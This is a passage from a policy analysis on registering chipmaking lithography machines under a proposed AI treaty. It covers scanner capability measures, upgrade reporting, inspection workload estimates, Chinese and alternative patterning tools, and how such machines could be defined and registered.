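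The bureau then separated the two bands in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It reasoned that machines in the weaker band also had legitimate uses in making older chips and did not warrant controls on whole countries. As a result, a scanner with an overlay of 1.5 nm needs a licence to be sent anywhere in China, while whether one at 1.6 nm needs a licence depends on the buyer and the use. The American rules do measure capability. The real gap behind Fedasiuk and Torres's complaint is that the rules treat slightly weaker immersion machines much more leniently, although those machines can also make 7 nm chips.

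A treaty should classify scanners by what they can do rather than what they were designed to do, since the fabs of concern are using them to make finer chips than their designers intended. The bureau kept a test of capability for scanners in 2023. It replaced "capable of" with "designed" in several entries for deposition tools that year, because the broader phrase might have covered equipment for older chips.

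### Four ways to describe a machine

An exporter uses these definitions to classify a scanner when shipping it, but a registry would have to keep its entry accurate for as long as the scanner works, which CNAS thinks could be 30 years with ASML's maintenance. The treaty proposals don't specify the details of such an entry, so the options below are inferred from export controls and from how fabs work.

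| Possible entry | Who can check it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Any inspector, using the nameplate and the maker's sales records | An upgrade changes the machine but not its name |
| Measured optics and overlay | The maker, or inspectors with test wafers and a measuring tool | Optics rarely change, but overlay changes with upgrades and wear |
| Best node in use | The fab, or inspectors who can see its products or process records | The fab changes products or moves the scanner to another line |
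| Best node reachable after known upgrades | Nobody directly, though engineers can estimate it | Any fab, anywhere, finds a better method |

The **model name** is the easiest entry to check and the hardest to fake, because the maker has its own record of what it sold. But it is too crude to use alone. Two scanners with the same name may differ in overlay and speed after ten years of upgrades, and a list of names omits new models until somebody adds them.

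A scanner's wavelength and maximum numerical aperture are built into the machine, and changing the maximum aperture means replacing the projection optics. Overlay is harder to verify. An inspector could watch the scanner print two layers of test marks and measure how far apart they land, but the operator could put the machine slightly out of adjustment beforehand. The test can therefore show only that the scanner is at least as good as its score, so the record should keep the best overlay anyone has measured on the machine, starting with the maker's tests at delivery.

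Measuring tools have errors too. The bureau's 2024 rule controls certain overlay tools that are accurate to 0.5 nm or better. A tool with an error of 0.5 nm could not reliably distinguish a scanner at 1.4 nm from one at 1.6 nm. A treaty that placed heavy obligations only on scanners on one side of the 1.50 nm line would lead to repeated disputes, so it would do better to apply the same basic reporting duty to all immersion scanners.

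The **best node in use** describes the fab as much as the scanner. In the pitch formula, the wavelength and aperture are properties of the scanner, but k₁ also depends on the masks, the light-sensitive coating and the software that adjusts the pattern. How many times the fab can divide the pitch depends mostly on its etching and deposition tools and its engineers' skill. If SMIC moved a scanner from its 7 nm line to a line for car chips, the entry would change even though the scanner had not.

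Another problem is which number to record. SMIC's N+3, nominally a 7 nm process, has finer wire spacing than Intel's 18A but much lower transistor density. The bureau's 2023 rule avoids company labels by defining "advanced-node" by the chip's properties. A logic chip qualifies if its transistors are non-planar (built upwards from the silicon instead of lying flat) or if it is at 16/14 nm or below. The criterion for flash memory is the number of layers, and for DRAM, the kind of memory used in high-bandwidth stacks, it is half-pitch. An inspector could apply much of this rule to a finished chip without knowing which scanner printed it.

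Suppliers often don't know what a fab makes. One commenter on the bureau's earlier rules said that most firms selling goods such as chipmaking parts and materials could not tell whether a restricted fab would end up using them. Scanner makers are better placed to know, since equipment exporters typically have staff on site. The bureau required a licence when a supplier knew that certain goods would go into chipmaking in China but did not know whether the chips were advanced. A treaty could similarly have inspectors assume that a fab makes the most advanced chips its equipment allows if it will not show them what it makes.

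**The best node reachable after known upgrades** is the entry closest to what a treaty needs to know, and the hardest to verify. A discovery in another country can make it wrong overnight. It would also be a poor thing to ask states to declare, because a government has a strong incentive to say its scanners can do no better than 28 nm, and nobody could prove otherwise until the chips appeared. Fedasiuk and Torres mention a Chinese-built immersion scanner, designed for 28 nm chips, that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm.

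States should probably declare only facts that someone else can check. Each scanner's record would give its model, wavelength, maximum aperture, best measured overlay, rated wafers per hour and installed upgrades, and the fab's record would give the node in use. The treaty body's own engineers would estimate the most advanced node each model could reach with a given set of upgrades, and any change to an estimate would apply to every such machine at once.

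### Which upgrades to report

The bureau's 2024 rule is a useful starting point because it lists many of the upgrades that can improve a DUV scanner's performance. Some of its thresholds are too strict to copy, because the rule restricts the sale of these upgrades, whereas a registry would only need to record them.

Any change to the wavelength or maximum aperture should trigger a new report, since it changes the class of machine. So should installing any part or software meant to improve overlay, such as a new wafer stage, better alignment sensors or a program that corrects for distortion. The trigger should be the installation rather than a measured improvement, because gains of a tenth of a nanometre are easy to dispute.

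The registry needs a threshold for reporting increases in a scanner's speed. The American rule covers parts that raise a controlled scanner's output by more than 1%, which in a registry would produce a stream of reports about minor tuning. A threshold of 10% would be more practical and would still catch the changes that matter. Fedasiuk and Torres give a range of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for the immersion scanners that China mostly buys. Going from the bottom to the top of that range raises output by 20%, which for a fab with five scanners is like getting a sixth.

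Some upgrades may involve no delivery. If the maker shipped the scanner with a feature switched off, a software key can turn it on. The bureau classifies such keys together with the software or hardware they unlock, and a registry should likewise treat an unlocked feature as an upgrade.

Other improvements are made outside the scanner. A separate tool can measure each wafer's shape before exposure so that the scanner can correct for it. Computational lithography software redraws the mask pattern to allow for printing distortions, and the bureau says it can bring the smallest feature of a DUV process below 40 nm. Design software can divide a pattern among several masks. One purchase may improve every scanner in the building, so the fab should report it once, in the fab's record. Routine servicing and like-for-like replacement parts would need no capability report.

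The owner would normally make the report, but the companies that service scanners could provide a check. The bureau tells exporters to be suspicious if a customer asks them to service a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced work. A treaty could go further and require service engineers to report any such alteration to the treaty body.

That would not help where a fab's own engineers or a local company upgrade and maintain the scanner. Fedasiuk and Torres cite reports that Chinese engineers are developing their own tools to make 7 nm chips on ASML's older machines. Inspectors could compare a scanner's parts and software with its record, though a fab might restore the old configuration before a scheduled visit. The fab would find it harder to disguise chips it had already sold. If the wires in those chips were finer than the fab's recorded equipment should allow, inspectors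 would know that an upgrade or a machine was missing from the registry.

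## Which kinds of machine to include, and what each adds to the work

A treaty could set the registry's scope at any of five levels. The narrowest would cover only EUV scanners. The second would add immersion DUV machines, the third dry 193 nm machines, the fourth 248 nm machines, and the fifth i-line machines. The proposals for AI treaties don't compare these options, but the manufacturers' sales figures allow a rough comparison.

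### How many machines there are

ASML (2025) breaks down its sales by class in its annual report, and Nikon (2026) does the same for the year to March 2026. The Canon column below gives the company's forecast for 2026, from its *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The last column is a rough estimate.

| Class | ASML, 2025 | Nikon, year to March 2026 | Canon, 2026 forecast | Total per year | Machines in use |
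|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 48 | none made | none made | 48 | 350 |
| Immersion DUV | 131 | 0 | none made | 131 | 2,000 |
| Dry 193 nm | 16 | 3 | none made | 19 | 500 |
| 248 nm | 78 | 4 | 69 | 151 | 3,200 |
| i-line and similar | 54 | 20 | 169 | 243 | 3,700 |

The total of 592 combines slightly different periods, omits Chinese makers, and includes a Canon forecast that looks ambitious, since Canon sold only 44 machines in the first quarter. But it is close to Nikon's estimate of the world market, 570 machines in 2025. Subtracting ASML's and Nikon's sales from 570 leaves 216 for Canon and everyone else, or 248 if Nikon's estimate covers only new machines. Canon's forecast of 238 falls between these figures.

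Sales of older classes vary far more from year to year. ASML's sales of 248 nm machines fell from 184 in 2023 to 78 in 2025, while its immersion sales stayed between 125 and 131. Under a plan approved by Japan's economy ministry, Canon will be able to make 71 more i-line and 55 more 248 nm machines a year by 2028 than it could in 2023 (METI, *供給確保計画の概要*, 2025). A registry of the older classes would probably keep growing for reasons that have little to do with AI.

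The estimates of machines in use are much less reliable than the sales figures. ASML sold 145 EUV machines from 2023 to 2025. If its yearly sales had risen in a straight line from zero in 2012 to 53 in 2023, it would have sold about 265 more before 2023, for a total of 410. Sales probably started more slowly than that, so 350 is a reasonable working figure, give or take 100. For the other classes, the estimate is 15 years of sales at the average rate of the last three years. Canon's forecast is used as its sales figure for every year.

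These older-class estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. They may be too low, because a well-maintained scanner can run for 30 years and dry 193 nm machines presumably sold faster before immersion replaced them at the leading edge. They may also be too high, because some machines appear in the sales figures twice. ASML buys back old scanners, refurbishes them and resells them, and 27 of the 327 machines it sold in 2025 were used, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

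### What each class contributes to AI chips

EUV machines contribute the most, and their contribution is growing. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that AI processors are moving from 4 nm to 3 nm, which takes more lithography, and that memory makers are replacing multi-patterned DUV layers with single EUV exposures. A list of EUV machines therefore increasingly covers the production of an AI processor's memory as well as the processor itself. The machines are also getting faster. ASML's current standard model exposes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, according to the company's *Strategic report*.

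Immersion scanners come next, since a dozen or so could be enough to make China's AI chips if the rest of the fab worked.

The area that a given circuit takes up is a rough measure of how much worse a fab would do with even older machines. It grows with the square of the half-pitch. At the single-exposure limits, a circuit that fits in 1 cm² with EUV would need about 12 cm² with immersion DUV, 26 with dry 193 nm, 43 with 248 nm and 188 with i-line. Multi-patterning shrinks all the DUV figures, and it probably helps immersion machines most because their overlay is usually better.

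Going from immersion to dry 193 nm machines only doubles the area a circuit takes up, so on optics alone it is a less natural cutoff than the control lists suggest. A fab with only dry machines would get perhaps half as many processors from a wafer, and they would use more power, but a state that badly wanted AI chips might accept that. Going from 248 nm to i-line increases the area more than fourfold, and it's hard to imagine anyone making useful AI processors entirely on i-line machines.

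Listing the older classes of machine would give inspectors more to check but do little to deter cheating, even though those machines print the coarser layers of AI chips. A secret fab needs several classes at once, so the scarcest class limits what it can do. Extra i-line machines are little use to a fab that can't get an immersion scanner, and a fab that has one can probably find the older machines second-hand.

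### The inspection workload

The treaty body's work can be estimated with a simple formula:

yearly staff-days = (sites × visits × team size × days) + (machines × checking time) + (notifications × handling time)

In this example, a site is one campus, which may have several fabs. Each site is assumed to get two three-day visits a year from a team of four, or 24 inspector-days a year. Checking a machine's identity and location against its record takes a quarter of a day, once a year. Each machine also generates one notification every two years, which takes a fifth of a day to handle. Each machine therefore adds 0.35 days of work a year.

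The numbers of owners and sites are also assumptions, and they are the weakest inputs. The first row has some basis. The main EUV owners are TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron, along with a few newcomers and research centres, and four customers accounted for 61.2% of ASML's total sales in 2025. The lower rows are guesses at how quickly the number of owners grows as the machines get older.

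| Scope | Machines | Owners | Sites | Days for site visits | Days for machines and notifications | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV only | 350 | 8 | 20 | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Plus immersion DUV | 2,350 | 30 | 80 | 1,920 | 820 | 2,740 |
| Plus dry 193 nm | 2,850 | 40 | 110 | 2,640 | 1,000 | 3,640 |
| Plus 248 nm | 6,050 | 100 | 250 | 6,000 | 2,120 | 8,120 |
| Plus i-line | 9,750 | 250 | 500 | 12,000 | 3,410 | 15,410 |

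On these assumptions, the amount of work depends mostly on the number of sites. For the registry of EUV and immersion machines, doubling the machines at the same 80 sites raises the total by 30%, while spreading the same machines over 160 sites raises it by 70%. A site would need about 69 scanners before its machines took as much work as the visits themselves, and the average for this registry is 29.

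This result depends on how thorough the checks are. If inspectors also measured each scanner's overlay, and checking a machine then took a full day, the machines in that row would take about 2,590 days and the visits 1,920. The workload would then depend mainly on the number of machines, and inspectors could reduce it by testing only a sample.

An international body could afford even the widest registry. If each person can do 100 days of this work a year, a registry of EUV tools alone would need about six people and the widest registry about 150. The widest would also require 1,000 site visits a year, about a third of the number of field inspections the IAEA carries out. The formula leaves out the work of each national authority and the owners' costs, such as escorting inspectors and protecting trade secrets. The owners' costs would be hardest to bear for small fabs with a few old machines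 and no compliance staff.

### Where each line would fall

An **EUV-only** registry would be hard to dispute, because EUV machines have one supplier and few owners, and their 13.5 nm light clearly distinguishes them from other classes. A treaty body could have the registry running within months. But it would not cover China's known AI chip production or any DUV fab that another state set up to avoid the treaty.

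**Adding immersion DUV** brings in that production and makes the work four or five times larger. The list would still be easy to check against sales records, because ASML has had this market almost to itself. *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Nikon sold no immersion scanners in its last financial year. However, Nikon's forecast for the year to March 2027 includes three, and Nikon (2026) told investors that several major chipmakers had made more specific inquiries about its latest immersion model. If Nikon does return to the market, checking the list against two manufacturers' records would still be manageable.

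**Adding dry 193 nm machines** is the smallest step, with about 19 new machines a year. Many existing ones are probably in fabs that inspectors would already be visiting. The argument for including them is that they would be the obvious fallback if a treaty covered only immersion scanners. The argument against is that nobody is known to be making AI processors with dry machines, so including them might bring in 30 new sites to guard against something that may never happen.

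**Adding 248 nm and i-line machines** would mostly bring in owners that make chips for cars, power supplies, sensors and household goods. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a panel of the US Congress, notes that older chips are also common in weapons. Some governments would therefore have to let foreign inspectors into military suppliers to check machines that could barely contribute to AI. The cross-check with sales records would also be weaker, because ASML made only about half of the 248 nm machines in the sales table and under a quarter of the i-line ones. Used-equipment dealers would have to report too.

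The older machines could also be divided by wafer size. In the same investigation, the committee recommends that export controls on China cover all chipmaking equipment able to process 300 mm wafers, the size on which leading fabs make AI chips. Many fabs for power chips and sensors still use 200 mm or smaller wafers, so a treaty that listed dry scanners only if they could handle 300 mm would leave out many of those fabs. Inspectors can easily check wafer size. A cheater could fall back on 200 mm wafers, but each has less than half the area, and the fab would need a full set of other equipment to match. Negotiators would have to worry more than the committee about covering too much equipment, because the committee wants to slow China down, while a treaty would apply to the negotiators' own fabs.

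Widening the list to include dry scanners would also do little to balance the burden between states. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China bought most of the dry scanners ASML sold in 2023 and 2024 as well. If Beijing objects to a list that includes immersion machines, adding dry ones would not make it more attractive.

### Full records for some machines, totals for the rest

A treaty could monitor some listed machines more closely than others. EUV and immersion scanners could have full individual records, with notifications and regular visits. For the rest, each national authority would report once a year the number of machines of each class at each site.

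Suppose the yearly return for each of the other 420 sites takes half a day to process, and inspectors visit 5% of those sites a year to check the totals. That adds about 460 days of work to the 2,740 for EUV and immersion machines. The total of 3,200 days is about a fifth of the work needed to give every machine a full record.

The totals are much less informative. If a fab reports 12 machines one year and 12 the next, it may have sold one and bought another without anyone outside knowing. A missing machine would show up only if the totals stopped adding up across all sites, and a few unreported scrappings could hide it. The totals would still give the treaty body a list of owners and sites, and an early sign if someone began collecting old scanners. They would also make it easier to move a class into the upper tier later, because the treaty body would know whom to ask.

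It is harder to decide whether to include dry 193 nm machines. A sensible compromise would be to give each one a short entry with its model, serial number and site, but no regular visits unless an immersion or EUV scanner is at the same site. There are about 500 of these machines, so this would take little work, and it would make them much less attractive as a fallback.

The tiers would also give owners a reason to misclassify machines. An owner might declare an immersion scanner as dry, for example. Inspectors should be able to detect this from the maker's sales records, or on a visit by looking for the supply of very pure water that an immersion scanner needs at the lens. The registry could also require more than identity and location for machines in the upper tier. ASML already bills monthly for some light-source maintenance based on the number of pulses each source fires, so a running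 measure of use already exists for machines on these contracts. That measure would be more useful to inspectors than a long list of i-line machines.

### Whether other equipment would be worth more

If the treaty body has capacity left over, older scanners may not be the best use of it. Fabs and their suppliers bought $135.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association, and ASML's scanners made up only about a fifth of that. The registry can't list everything. In 2025 ASML sold 208 measuring and inspection systems, more than its EUV and immersion scanners combined. But a few other kinds of equipment are scarce enough to consider including.

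Mask writers draw the patterns on the masks that scanners use. Because one mask can print a great many wafers, there are far fewer mask writers than scanners, and counting them is almost no help in estimating how many chips a state can make. A writer that took 10 hours per mask and ran 7,000 hours a year would make 700 masks, enough for six complete sets for a 7 nm chip that needs 116 exposures, each with its own mask. A secret fab needs one set, which a declared mask shop could write between legitimate orders and send out in a few small boxes.

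Including mask writers could also help inspectors find out what a fab is about to print, which they can't learn from a registry of scanners. By examining masks, an inspector might recognise an undeclared AI processor before the first wafer was exposed. But chip designers guard these patterns closely and would resist. Without access to the masks, the treaty body would learn little from a list of mask writers except where to look. The list would probably still be more useful per entry than a list of 248 nm scanners.

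Mask inspection tools, which look for defects in a finished mask, are a weaker candidate for the registry. A cheater without one could print test wafers and look for repeated defects on them. This is slow, and some bad masks would get through, but a state making chips in secret would probably tolerate a lower yield.

Packaging machines are more promising, and they complicate any cut-off based on wavelength. They print the wiring between a processor and its memory, which is coarse work, so many of them use i-line light and would fall into the oldest class, yet AI is driving their sales. Canon's packaging machines sold better in 2025 than in 2024, while demand for its machines for memory and power chips was weak, according to Canon's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026). Canon (2026) reported further growth in packaging machines in the second quarter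 of 2026. ASML shipped its first packaging scanner in 2025, and Nikon has its first order for a packaging system. Nikon's system is designed for large substrates, so a treaty that defined a scanner by its ability to print on silicon wafers might miss it.

A simple wavelength rule would treat a new packaging machine on an AI line the same as a 20-year-old i-line machine in a sensor factory, though the packaging machine matters far more to a treaty. Packaging machines are still poor targets for control, because they print coarse patterns, several companies make them, and a determined cheater could adapt older equipment. The packaging sites are better targets, because nearly every high-end AI processor has to pass through a packaging line, where inspectors could count finished processors directly.

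The same is mostly true of high-bandwidth memory. A registry of EUV and immersion scanners would cover most of the fabs that make the memory chips, and the treaty body could monitor the three makers' assembly lines without listing every bonding machine. The money needed to visit the 250 sites that enter the registry only if it includes i-line tools could instead pay for permanent inspectors at many packaging and memory plants.

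### Data that would settle the cut-off

ASML, Nikon and Canon could replace the weakest numbers here fairly quickly by each giving a neutral body a count of the machines they service, by class, owner and site. These counts would leave out machines that owners or third parties maintain, so the body would also need figures from used-equipment dealers. If immersion scanners turned out to be at 200 sites instead of 80, the work for EUV and immersion together would roughly double, to about 5,600 days.

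A trial could settle whether dry 193 nm machines belong in the upper tier. A research fab would use its best dry scanner to print the critical layers of a known AI processor, with no limit on multi-patterning, and measure the overlay, the yield and the scanner hours per working chip. If a working chip cost 50 times as much as one made with immersion, yearly totals would be enough for dry machines. If it cost only three times as much, the treaty should require full records for them from the start.

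Inspectors also need to try the checks in a working fab. Two or three practice visits would show whether identifying a scanner takes ten minutes or half a day, and how long a team needs at a site. Those two times determine whether a wider list would mainly add travel or time beside each machine.

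## Scanners from new makers, and machines that print by other means

A treaty body can check declarations against sales records only for machines that ASML, Nikon and Canon made. China now builds its own scanners, and several companies are working on ways to print fine patterns without a scanner. Outsiders know little about many of these machines. The treaty body would have to learn of them at the factory, and the treaty would need a definition that covers methods nobody is using yet.

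### What China's scanners can do

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) mostly sells older kinds of machine. The most advanced scanner it ships is a dry 193 nm model for 90 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a 248 nm scanner with an overlay of 15 nm, roughly six times the 2.4 nm upper limit in the American overlay test.

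SMEE also announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no fab has ever deployed it, according to Tom's Hardware. At a trade show in 2026, SMEE said the machine was in final validation with a customer, according to an online post cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). In November the company showed a new generation of machines. It claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its chip-printing models were Chinese and that volume production was under way, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). These are all SMEE's own claims, and none comes with results from a customer's fab.

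The evidence is better for an immersion scanner from the Shanghai startup Yuliangsheng, which SMIC has been testing since at least September 2025. The Financial Times compared it to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. SMIC hopes to make 7 nm chips with it by multi-patterning, but a year later engineers were still trying it on simpler chips, according to TrendForce. TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* (2026) reports that SMIC and other fabs still run production on ASML machines, and that the bank UBS put Chinese lithography about where ASML was in 2004. Nobody has published the new scanner's overlay or speed.

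Reports disagree about who makes China's homegrown DUV machine. In July 2026 the first report, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, did not identify the company. A day later Potkin (2026) of Reuters, citing one unnamed source, named it as the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna, which had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Potkin also reported that Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and had not yet delivered any. Two days after that, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna was delivering its first five. In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng was building its own machine and expected to finish 12 by the end of the year. Aishengna has no website and shares an address with Yuliangsheng, so the two plans may overlap.

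The total for 2026 could therefore be 5, 12 or 17 machines. By the earlier estimate, 13 ASML immersion scanners running half the time could print all the wafers Huawei needs for its 2026 target. The Chinese machines are presumably much slower, but a registry that miscounted them by a dozen could not be trusted for long.

China's EUV machine is much further from production. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It said the machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. Tom's Hardware states that it had not exposed a wafer. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to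 WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

That same month the startup Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source, as Li reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026). ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. With a fortieth of the light, a scanner that now exposes 230 wafers an hour would expose about six, even if its other parts were as good as ASML's. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within a decade, and one suggests that such announcements are partly meant to get export controls lifted. The mirrors may be a bigger obstacle than the light, since Reuters' sources blamed the prototype's shortcomings mainly on its optics.

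### Printing without a scanner

A nanoimprint machine works like a stamp. It puts tiny drops of a light-sensitive liquid on the wafer, presses a patterned plate into them, hardens the liquid with ultraviolet light and lifts the plate off. The plate has the pattern at the size it will be printed, so how fine the print is depends on the plate and not on the wavelength of the light.

Because the plate touches the wafer, a speck of dust can damage the plate, which then prints the same flaw on every chip that follows. Large AI processors are especially sensitive to these defects. If the machine leaves one fatal defect per 100 cm² on each of 12 fine layers, a processor with an area of 8 cm² survives all 12 with probability e^(−0.96), or 38%. With one defect per 10 cm², fewer than one processor in 10,000 survives. The real figures would be somewhat better because designers include spare circuits.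 Memory chips have enough spare cells to tolerate more defects.

Canon put a nanoimprint machine on sale in October 2023, quoting a minimum line width of 14 nm, and shipped one to a research consortium in Texas the following year. Prinano, a Chinese company, said in August 2025 that it had delivered a nanoimprint machine to a customer in China.

An electron-beam writer steers a beam of electrons across the wafer and draws the pattern directly, with no mask. Laboratories have used such machines for decades, and mask shops draw masks in much the same way. Electron beams can draw very fine lines, but they are slow:

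time per layer = dose × patterned area / beam current

The dose is the electric charge that each square centimetre of the coating needs. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². If the pattern covers half of it and the dose is 30 microcoulombs per cm², the machine has to deliver about 10,600 microcoulombs. One beam of 10 nanoamps would take 12 days. Many beams adding up to 1 microamp would take about three hours.

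Raising the current further is difficult because electrons repel one another, which blurs the pattern. Finer patterns also tend to need a higher dose. The Dutch company Mapper spent most of two decades on a machine with thousands of beams before it went bankrupt in 2018. ASML bought its patents. Multibeam, a Californian company, has since sold a multi-beam writer to the American chipmaker SkyWater.

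X-rays have a wavelength of around 1 nm and pass straight through ordinary lenses, so the traditional method of X-ray lithography places a full-size mask just above the wafer and prints its shadow. IBM and several Japanese companies worked on this in the 1980s and 1990s, but the masks were thin membranes that distorted easily and were hard to make without flaws. Substrate, a startup in San Francisco, revived the idea in October 2025 with an X-ray source based on a particle accelerator. It showed printed features of about 12 nm, but no finished chips. Substrate plans to use its machines in its own fabs instead of selling them, so there might never be a sale for the registry to record.

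The Norwegian startup Lace Lithography is developing a method that prints with helium atoms, which have no charge and so don't repel one another as electrons do. The method is at an earlier stage than the others.

### How the speeds compare

Comparing exposures per hour would overstate an immersion scanner's output, because the scanner may need four exposures for a layer that another method prints in one pass. ASML's best immersion scanners expose 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 82 finished layers at four exposures each. Suppose a nanoimprint machine stamps each wafer in 90 places, at 1.5 seconds each, and takes another 15 seconds to load and align it. It would print 24 wafers an hour.

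The last column below gives the time one machine needs to print 12 critical layers on 330 wafers. By the earlier estimate, that many wafers would yield 10,000 working AI processors if half of those printed fail.

| Machine | Wafers per hour, for one finished layer | Time for the 330 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanner, four exposures per layer | 82 | 2 days |
| Nanoimprint, one stamping station | 24 | 7 days |
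| Electron beams, 1 microamp in total | 0.34 | 16 months |
| One electron beam, 10 nanoamps | 0.0034 | 133 years |

A cheater who needs only one cluster of chips might print them with multi-beam writers, since ten of these machines could print these layers in about seven weeks. No commercial fab would print whole chips this way, because each machine is 240 times slower than a scanner. The seven-week estimate is optimistic, because it ignores defects, alignment problems and the higher dose for fine patterns. Even so, a treaty shouldn't exempt a machine just because it is too slow to make money.

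### Registering a machine at the factory

The proposals for AI treaties don't explain how to register a scanner that has no outside sales record, so the procedure here borrows from arms control.

Each state would first declare every site that assembles covered machines, including government laboratories. The maker would declare each machine when final assembly begins and attach a permanent identifier before the machine exposes its first wafer. This timing makes the rule easy to enforce, because any machine found exposing wafers without an identifier is in violation, and inspectors don't have to work out when or where it was built.

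Inspectors would also need to know that no machines leave the assembly plant unregistered. One model is the 1987 missile treaty, under which inspectors watched factory exits around the clock. Keeping two inspectors on duty in each of three shifts would take 2,190 staff-days a year for one plant, about 80% of the 2,740 estimated for all the routine work on EUV and immersion machines. Visiting the plant for each new machine would take much less staff time. If a team of four spent three days on each, 20 machines a year would take 240 staff-days. Cameras at the exits could cover the time between visits, and inspectors could compare the number of machines with the parts delivered to the plant.

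ASML, Nikon and Canon would have to follow the same procedure, because China would be unlikely to open its plants otherwise. This would also mean that the treaty body no longer had to rely on the companies' own sales records.

Purchases of major parts would provide another check. Few companies make projection optics, light sources or moving stages good enough for a scanner. Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for DUV light sources, according to TNW. Tom's Hardware attributes China's low output of immersion scanners in 2026 to delays in getting parts, many of which come from Japan. If suppliers reported each sale, the treaty body could estimate how many scanners a maker was able to build. Lenses would probably give the best count, because owners rarely replace them, while light sources wear out and have to be replaced.

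Second-hand parts are harder to track. Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss lenses, according to the Financial Times's sources, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders suggested that the lenses could come from China's second-hand market. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that ASML denied shipping an EUV machine, or parts designed for one, to China. That denial is consistent with the account of the Shenzhen prototype, whose builders took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Dealers, auction houses and the banks that sell off old equipment would therefore have to report sales too.

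This check will weaken as China replaces foreign parts. Huawei has invested in one Chinese company that makes precision optics and another that makes light sources. Once Chinese scanners contain only Chinese parts, the reports will all come from companies in one country, and a government that wanted to hide a scanner could make the reports match. The treaty body would learn more if reporting began while some suppliers were still abroad.

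### When a prototype should enter the registry

A rule that required registration at sale would probably never cover the Shenzhen prototype, since the government runs the project and may never sell the machine. If the rule required registration only once a machine had made a working chip, the prototype could stay off the registry until 2028 or 2030, when its builders might already know how to make more. Requiring registration at first EUV light would have covered the prototype in early 2025, but it would also cover a light source on a laboratory bench.

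New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, offers two models for when a registry should start to cover a new machine. A new missile came under the treaty when it first left its factory. A new missile silo, which never leaves its site, came under it when the builders first installed and closed the door. The Shenzhen prototype is more like the silo, because it fills nearly a whole factory floor and its builders may use it where it stands.

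The equivalent for a prototype would be when its builders first install the light source or beam, the optics or plate, and a wafer stage together, so that it could expose a wafer. A short first entry could give the location, the method and the wavelength if it has one. Performance figures could wait until the machine printed wafers for use in chips. Builders would object less to this, since the early figures are the ones they most want to keep from competitors.

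The rule would make secrecy a violation, but it would still depend on honesty. Engineers on the Shenzhen project worked under false names, according to Reuters, and inspectors can't visit a laboratory they don't know about. They would more likely learn of a hidden one from a former employee, or from purchases of parts that matched no declared machine.

### Naming the technology or describing what it does

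A treaty could name the machines it covers, such as "EUV and immersion DUV scanners", or it could cover any machine that can pattern below a stated pitch and faster than a stated rate. For example, the limits could be a pitch of 90 nm without multi-patterning, which matches the 45 nm half-pitch in export controls, and a rate of one finished wafer layer an hour.

| Machine | Covered by name? | Covered by function? |
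|---|---|---|
| Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner | Yes | Yes, unless it is extremely slow |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Yes | Unknown, as nobody has reported its speed |
| Dry 193 nm scanner | No | No |
| Canon's nanoimprint machine | No | Yes |
| Substrate's X-ray machine | No | Yes, if it reaches a useful speed |
| Multi-beam electron writer at 0.34 wafers an hour | No | No |

The functional definition handles new methods better because it covers nanoimprint, and would cover a successful X-ray machine, without an amendment to the treaty. The electron writer shows that the rate is hard to set. A limit of 0.1 wafers an hour would cover it but exclude a laboratory's single-beam machine, which is about 30 times too slow. The limit should apply to the combined output of all the machines at a site, or an owner could install several that each fall just below it.

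The list of names is much easier to check than pitch and rate. An inspector can identify an immersion scanner from its nameplate and water supply, without switching it on. An operator can spoil tests of pitch and rate as easily as tests of overlay. Inspectors could instead check the number of beams and the maximum current on electron writers, and the number of stamping stations on nanoimprint machines. It isn't yet clear what inspectors should measure on X-ray or atom-beam machines.

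European export controls already mix the two approaches. They name imprint machines and electron-beam writers, and set limits on feature size for the former and on beam size or overlay for the latter. They have no test of speed, but that omission matters less for export licensing than it would for a registry that had to exempt ordinary laboratories.

A treaty could require full records and regular inspections for machines on the named list, and only a report for other machines that meet the functional definition. Substrate, for example, would have to tell its national authority about a machine that met the pitch and rate limits before using it for production, even if X-ray lithography was not on the list. The treaty body could then inspect the machine and decide whether it needed a full record. Makers unsure whether a machine met the definition could report it anyway, since an unnecessary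 report would take only a few hours of paperwork.

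## What counts as one scanner, and what its record would contain

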